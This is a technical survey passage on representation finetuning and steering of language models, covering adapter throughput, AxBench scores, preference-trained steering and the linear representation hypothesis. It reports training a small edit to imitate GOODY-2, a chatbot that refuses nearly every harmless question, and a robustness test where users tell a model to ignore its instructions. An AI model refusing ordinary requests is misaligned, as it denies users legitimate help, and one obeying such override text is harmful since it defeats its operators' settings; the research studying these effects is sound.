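LoRA has the advantage when running a single finetuned model, because merging its updates into the model's weights leaves no extra step. Wu and colleagues measured LoReFT's delay by attaching untrained edits to LLaMA-7B and generating 256 tokens. Rank-8 edits in ten layers, applied at the last prompt token, added about 0.05 seconds in total. The delay grew with the rank and the number of layers, but it does not grow with the length of the answer, because the edits are applied only while the model reads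 the prompt. The test covered at most ten layers. Their commonsense and arithmetic models had edits in every layer (32, or 40 on LLaMA-13B), so the delay for those models would probably be longer.

### Serving many adapters at once

Merging isn't useful when one server runs hundreds of adapters, for example one per user, because merging one user's LoRA into the weights would change the model for everyone else. The server therefore keeps the adapters separate. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues argue that parameter count is the wrong measure in this setting, and that researchers should compare accuracy with throughput, the number of tokens a server processes per second.

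During prefill, a model processes all the prompt tokens at once, which gives the processor plenty of arithmetic to do for each weight it fetches from memory. During decode, the model generates one token per step and must fetch the weights again each time, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Servers reduce this waste by decoding many requests together so they share one fetch of the weights. Batching helps less when requests use separate adapters, because each request also needs its own small matrices at every step.

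The waiting is easy to estimate. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 295 half-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a batch of b vectors of length d goes through LoRA's matrix A, the number of operations per byte is

1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

which is always less than the rank r. For r = 16, b = 32 and d = 4,096 it is about 11, so the chip stands idle most of the time. DiReFT's multiplication has the same ratio.

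An adapter that acts only on the prompt avoids this overhead during decoding. The server applies it once, while processing the prompt, and then generates the answer with the unmodified model. The adapter still affects the answer through the key-value cache, which stores information about each prompt token that attention uses when generating later tokens.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues measured the throughput gain with Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s, assigning each request to one of 512 adapters at random. Prompt-only DiReFT at rank 8 reached 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA at rank 1, and prompt-only LoRA reached 1.87 times. Nearly all of the gain on this model therefore comes from applying the adapter only to the prompt, rather than from editing representations instead of weights. DiReFT had a clearer advantage on smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 2.21 times ordinary LoRA's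 throughput, compared with 1.83 times for prompt-only LoRA.

The test conditions favoured prompt-only adapters. A typical prompt had fewer than 20 tokens, while answers averaged around 1,000, so almost all the work was decoding. A service with long prompts and short answers would gain less.

### What prompt-only editing loses

Prompt-only adapters learned less from the same training data. On OpenThoughts with Llama 3.2 1B, rank-64 LoRA had a loss of 1.250 when applied to every token and 1.426 when applied only to the prompt. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues write that a higher rank can compensate for this. Their results partly support that for DiReFT, where rank 16 on the prompt (1.483) slightly beat rank 1 on all tokens (1.492), but not for LoRA, where rank 1 on all tokens (1.393) beat every prompt-only rank they tried.

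The effect on test scores was smaller. After instruction training on Tülu-3, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between prompt-only and all-token adapters when they pooled results from two models (p = 0.083). But on the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the all-token version scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.4 points. The 1B model showed no consistent pattern, but its scores, 14 to 20 out of 100, were too low for a good test.

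Mathematics was again the hardest case. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B directly on GSM8K answers, DiReFT at rank 8 solved 57.2% of the test problems with edits on all tokens and 47.7% with edits on the prompt alone. LoRA solved 60.8% and 56.1%, respectively. The researchers also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct final answer. Excluding one LoRA setting for which the paper gives two conflicting scores, the all-token version won ten of eleven comparisons on GSM8K, by up to 8.8 points. The researchers have no clear explanation for this gap, and they did not find it consistently on the harder MATH problems.

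The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on long texts and then gave it 120 writing tasks with a requested length. Prompt-only LoRA kept to the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA did, but prompt-only DiReFT wrote far too much. On most requests for 2,000 words or more, it kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and on the longer tasks its text was worse than the untrained model's. DiReFT with edits on all tokens did not have this problem.

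Two follow-up experiments ruled out simple causes. Raising DiReFT's rank from 16 to 128 did not stop the runaway answers. Prompt-only LoRA did not produce them even when restricted to the MLP, so LoRA's success doesn't depend on changing the attention matrices that write to the cache. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues conjecture that LoRA changes how the model encodes the prompt, while DiReFT injects a fixed signal that acts as an instruction to write at length. But part of DiReFT's edit is computed from h, so the edit is not literally fixed, and the experiments don't show why training would fail to use that part. The length tests also did not include LoReFT, which edited only the prompt in all of its 2024 experiments.

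## Steering a model and interpreting what was learned

Comparisons with LoRA measure how well a model learns a task from an edit. Users may also want to change how a model behaves on every request, for example to make it mention a subject or refuse to answer. Researchers call this steering when it works by changing the model's hidden representations.

### Steering vectors as a case of ReFT

The simplest steering tool is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the hidden representations at one layer. In activation addition, which Alex Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, this steering vector comes from two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Subtracting one prompt's hidden representation from the other's gives a vector a. The method adds a at every position of a new prompt, with a chosen strength c:

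Φ(h) = h + c·a

*ReFT* treats adding a constant vector as an intervention, since it consists of a function, a set of positions and a layer. A rank-1 LoReFT can also add a constant vector. If W equals R, Wh and Rh cancel, and the edit adds Rᵀb. With R = [1, 0, 0] and b = 2, it turns (3, 4, 5) into (5, 4, 5). If W and b are zero instead, the edit deletes the vector's component along R, giving (0, 4, 5). Representation engineering, a set of steering methods that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, includes the same deletion.

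Training optimizes a direction by gradient descent to make the desired answers likely, whereas subtraction only finds a direction in which two prompts differ. Training with a free W also lets the size of the change depend on the input, which added 11 points on arithmetic with LLaMA-7B.

### A chatbot that refuses

*ReFT* describes training an edit to Llama-2-chat on replies from GOODY-2, a satirical chatbot that refuses almost every question and gives a reason. The training data was GOODY-2's replies to five requests, including "What's 2+2?" and a request to plan a family road trip to Austin. The edit was the same kind used for the emoji chatbot (rank 4, layer 15, last prompt token), and training took less than 30 seconds on one Nvidia A100.

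The trained model was asked the same question about poodles and doodles as the emoji chatbot. It replied that this was a matter of personal preference and impossible to determine. The original Llama-2-chat hadn't picked a winner either, objecting that the two were not separate breeds. The result shows that a tiny edit can teach a model a way of answering from five examples. It doesn't show how often the model refuses, whether a user could persuade it to answer, or how the edit affects its other abilities.

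### Steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a test large enough to compare methods. They used two layers in each of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, an open model family from Google. For each layer they drew 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list. They used GPT-4o-mini to help produce 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept in the answer and half without.

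At test time, the steered model answers ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers used five instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept, then scored that strength on five others.

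They also tested whether each interpretability method could detect a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages steering results over each model's two layers and detection results over all four layers.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
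| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

Full finetuning scored 0.68, but the researchers ran it only on the 2B model and only for 20 concepts per layer. LoReFT did better than the other finetuning methods. It equalled prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind it on the larger one, which follows written instructions better.

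ReFT-r1 is a rank-1 method designed for both jobs. It learns one direction w and scores each token by h·w, with negative values set to zero. During training, it adds w to every token, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text, while a penalty pushes the other scores towards zero. After training, the researchers steer by adding w at a chosen strength, as with an ordinary steering vector. ReFT-r1 was the only steering vector that came near finetuning's performance. LoReFT had more capacity because it made rank-4 edits in four layers.

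The difference-in-means vector is the average representation of texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A linear probe is a direction trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. Both detected concepts very well but steered the model badly, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model express it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to rebuild each representation from a few active features out of many thousands. Other software labels the features. AxBench took its concepts from such labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the low SAE scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features of Gemma-2 9B by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. When each feature had its own steering strength, several sets of them steered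 about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though less well than prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's concepts, so the topics were easier. The low SAE scores in the table are therefore weak evidence against SAE directions themselves.

### Training on preferences

The methods in AxBench learned by imitating answers that contained the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, from the same Stanford group, instead gave each training instruction two answers, yᶜ with the concept and y without it. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares the two probabilities while the edit is active:

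Δ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

Dividing by the answers' lengths stops the longer one from dominating. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the original model gives the concept answer a low probability. Training raises Δ. A second term trains the model to favour y instead when the edit removes the steering direction or, for LoRA and LoReFT, has negative strength. The researchers also varied the strength at random during training.

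The next table gives AxBench scores for one layer of each Gemma-2 model and for the larger Gemma-3 models. "Imitation" is the ordinary objective, also used with random strengths.

| Model | Prompting | Vector, imitation | Vector, RePS | LoReFT, imitation | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.722 | 0.757 |
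| Gemma-3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.714 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.129 | 0.436 |

RePS improved the plain steering vector on every model, but the gain was small on Gemma-3. LoReFT got worse as the models grew, "failing almost catastrophically" in the researchers' words, even though they tried 168 settings for each method and objective on the large models. They suggest that a wider search might help. Longer answers may also be a cause, because LoReFT edited only the prompt and the limit on answers rose from 128 tokens for Gemma-2 to 768 for Gemma-3. Since the model and the limit changed together, the effect of each can't be determined from the scores.

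Subtracting a steering vector can also suppress a concept. A written instruction to avoid the concept usually worked better, but users could easily override it. When users told Gemma-3 27B to ignore its instructions, the RePS vector scored 0.734 for suppression, while a written instruction scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. Wu and colleagues ran these tests only with vectors, so they did not measure LoReFT's resistance to such attacks.

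### Steering through the prompt

Ordinary steering vectors act on every token, including the generated ones. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed vector to only a few tokens at each end of the prompt, a practice they borrowed from ReFT. They found that editing two tokens at each end gave the best balance between including the target concept and answering well.

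Their method also learns the strength along with the direction. Earlier methods needed hundreds of trial answers per concept to choose a strength. Learning both together can be unstable because the edit is the product of the two. Bao and colleagues derived that if one learns faster, the other must learn proportionally more slowly. In their experiments, a large starting value and a high learning rate for the strength worked better.

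With the imitation objective, the prompt-only vector scored 0.758 on Gemma-2 2B and 0.859 on the 9B model. A preference objective raised these scores to 0.803 and 0.905. Rank-4 LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.777, but those figures come from AxBench. In the RePS experiments, LoReFT scored 0.768 on the 2B model with imitation alone. The prompt-only vector's lead is therefore uncertain on the 2B model but clearer on the 9B model.

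An edit that ignores its input did badly on arithmetic but can be competitive at steering, probably because steering towards a concept requires much the same change whatever the prompt. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the preference-trained version scored 1.102, narrowly beating prompting at 1.060. Prompt-only editing can therefore work in a large model, so this restriction alone is less likely to have caused LoReFT's failure on Gemma-3.

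Bao and colleagues also measured how steering affects arithmetic, using a short version of GSM8K. Gemma-2 9B solved 93.0% of the problems without steering, 8.6% with an imitation-trained vector applied to all tokens, 68.4% with one applied to four prompt tokens, and 88.6% with a written steering instruction. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-32B were 97.0%, 6.6%, 78.2% and 93.4%. Restricting the edit to the prompt avoids most of the damage to arithmetic, but a written instruction does even less harm.

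With prompts of around 1,000 tokens, the four-token vector steered Gemma-2 9B less well than the all-token vector (0.49 against 0.64), but it steered Qwen2.5-32B better (1.04 against 0.75). Vectors applied to all tokens were the hardest to override when users asked the model to avoid the concept.

### Combining two edits

If a subspace holds one skill, it should be possible to train two skills in separate subspaces and use them together. *ReFT* reports a test of this on LLaMA-7B. The researchers split a rank-8 LoReFT into two groups of four rows. One group learned from 1,000 English sentence openings with German endings, and the other from 1,000 English instructions with answers. Each example updated only its own group. The combined edit is the sum of the two:

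h + R₁ᵀ(W₁h + b₁ − R₁h) + R₂ᵀ(W₂h + b₂ − R₂h)

All eight rows are orthonormal, so neither group changes the coordinates that the other sets. But the later layers process the sum as a whole, so the two behaviours may still not combine.

When asked how to reduce air pollution, the model with the German group alone produced a fragment meaning "the air is made clean". With the instruction group alone, it wrote an English list of six tips. With both, it wrote a list in German that suggested quieter roads, walking or cycling, and turning off the heating. A question about stopping a Linux process gave a similar result. The German was clumsy, but the model had combined the language of one dataset with the answer format of the other. Two questions are too few to show how reliably this works. The two groups were also trained in a single run that kept their rows at right angles, which separate runs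 wouldn't guarantee.

In *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, Zhou (2025) trained four LoReFT edits on Llama-2 7B with a small router network that switches each edit on or off. The method, CS-ReFT, won 93.94% of comparisons on Alpaca-Eval, against 85.60% for LoReFT. According to the acknowledgements, an AI system called Zochi did the research and writing, and human experts checked the results.

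The high score is poor evidence for composition. Zhou did not train known skills separately and then combine them, or test the edits without the router. The formula makes the rows within each edit orthonormal but does not prevent different edits from overlapping. The router reads only the first token, and Llama prompts normally begin with the same start marker. In that case, the router would receive the same vector every time and could not distinguish requests.

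The reported parameter count also looks wrong. Zhou gives 0.0098% of the model's parameters, or about 660,000. But the first layer of the router as described has 4,096 × 2,048 weights alone, about 8.4 million, as many as the LoRA in the same comparison.

Steering research in general has the same gap. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rated adaptation methods on several criteria and found the evidence on combining steering edits mixed or too limited to judge.

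### Storing text in one direction

*ReFT* also reports how much a single edit can memorise. The researchers used a rank-1 edit at one layer and only on the last prompt token, and removed W, which left

h + Rᵀ(b − Rh)

On LLaMA-7B, this edit has 4,097 parameters. The researchers trained it to make the model continue the prompt "ALIC#ID1->" with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In most layers, the edit made the model recite 2,048 tokens without an error. Recitation failed beyond that length, perhaps because the model's original training had used no longer texts.

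The book was probably in the model's training data, so the edit may have worked mainly as a cue for text that the weights already held. Two harder tests support this: recall was much worse when the book's words were scrambled, and the model could recall at most 128 random tokens. Those 128 tokens, drawn from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, still contain about 1,900 bits that the model could not have learned in training. The edit has ample space for them, since its 4,097 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,000 bits.

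In another test, each prompt contained a different ID number, and the model had to output the random token assigned to that ID. A single rank-1 edit at layer 20 of LLaMA-13B could store up to 256 of these ID-token pairs with near-perfect recall. According to the paper, this suggests that token identities overlap in the model's representations and that R can partly separate them.

The formula suggests a different reading, in which the result shows how flexibly the later layers respond to an edit, and the learned direction needn't have represented anything before training. The edit writes the same value b into the same slice of the vector for every prompt, so the slice itself can't distinguish one ID from another. That information must reach the later layers through the rest of the vector or through other tokens. Training then has to find a direction and a value that make those layers turn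 each ID into its assigned token.

### The dispute over linear subspaces

In the *ReFT* paper's instruction-following experiments, a few low-rank edits, each spread over many neurons, changed how the model handled a vast range of requests. The paper calls this "a serious challenge" to research that interprets neurons one at a time, and proposes starting from the assumption that a neuron's role varies with context. It also acknowledges that an edit may work by creating new causal pathways in the model or by changing the strength of existing ones.

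That concession weakens the argument. If an edit can create a pathway, its success shows that the subspace is a good place to control the model from, but not that the model already used it for that purpose. An interchange intervention gives better evidence because it copies a value that the model computed. LoReFT instead inserts a value learned in training, which may never occur in normal use. The memorisation tests are a clear case, since LLaMA had no prior concept of an arbitrary string of 128 tokens.

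The rows of R can't serve as a list of concepts either. Multiplying R, W and b by the same r × r rotation changes the rows but leaves the edit exactly the same, because the rotations cancel. Only the subspace that the rows span together could have a meaning.

Much of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions. A common form of the hypothesis also claims that a larger amount of a direction means more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both claims. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of them negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors in which each vector steers towards one task, but their sum steers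 towards an unrelated third task.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt optimised them to behave this way. Hewitt replies that difference-in-means and SAE vectors are no more natural, that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. This is a fair warning to people who interpret trained vectors, but it doesn't show that models ordinarily use such directions. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

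Ostermann and colleagues defend the weaker position that steering needs only approximately linear structure, as long as it is common and stable enough for edits to have predictable effects. They also note a drawback of giving up linearity, citing research in which some claims about what a network represents become empty once the mapping can be nonlinear.

Hewitt did not test LoReFT, but LoReFT can express the counterexamples. Adding a fixed vector is LoReFT with W = R, so the four strengths correspond to four rank-1 edits that share R and differ only in the number b. Changing that one number can therefore change the task. LoReFT's formula is linear in h apart from the constant b, but its effect on the answer depends on the later layers, which are not linear.

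This doesn't make LoReFT a worse way to finetune a model, because training needs only an edit that works, but it does limit what one can infer from a trained edit. Doubling an edit's strength may not double its effect on behaviour. When AxBench tested steering at earlier layers, increasing the strength at first made answers include the concept better, then worse. Other pairs of trained edits may not combine as the German and instruction edits did. To test whether a trained slice encodes a concept, a researcher would still need to run an interchange intervention on it.
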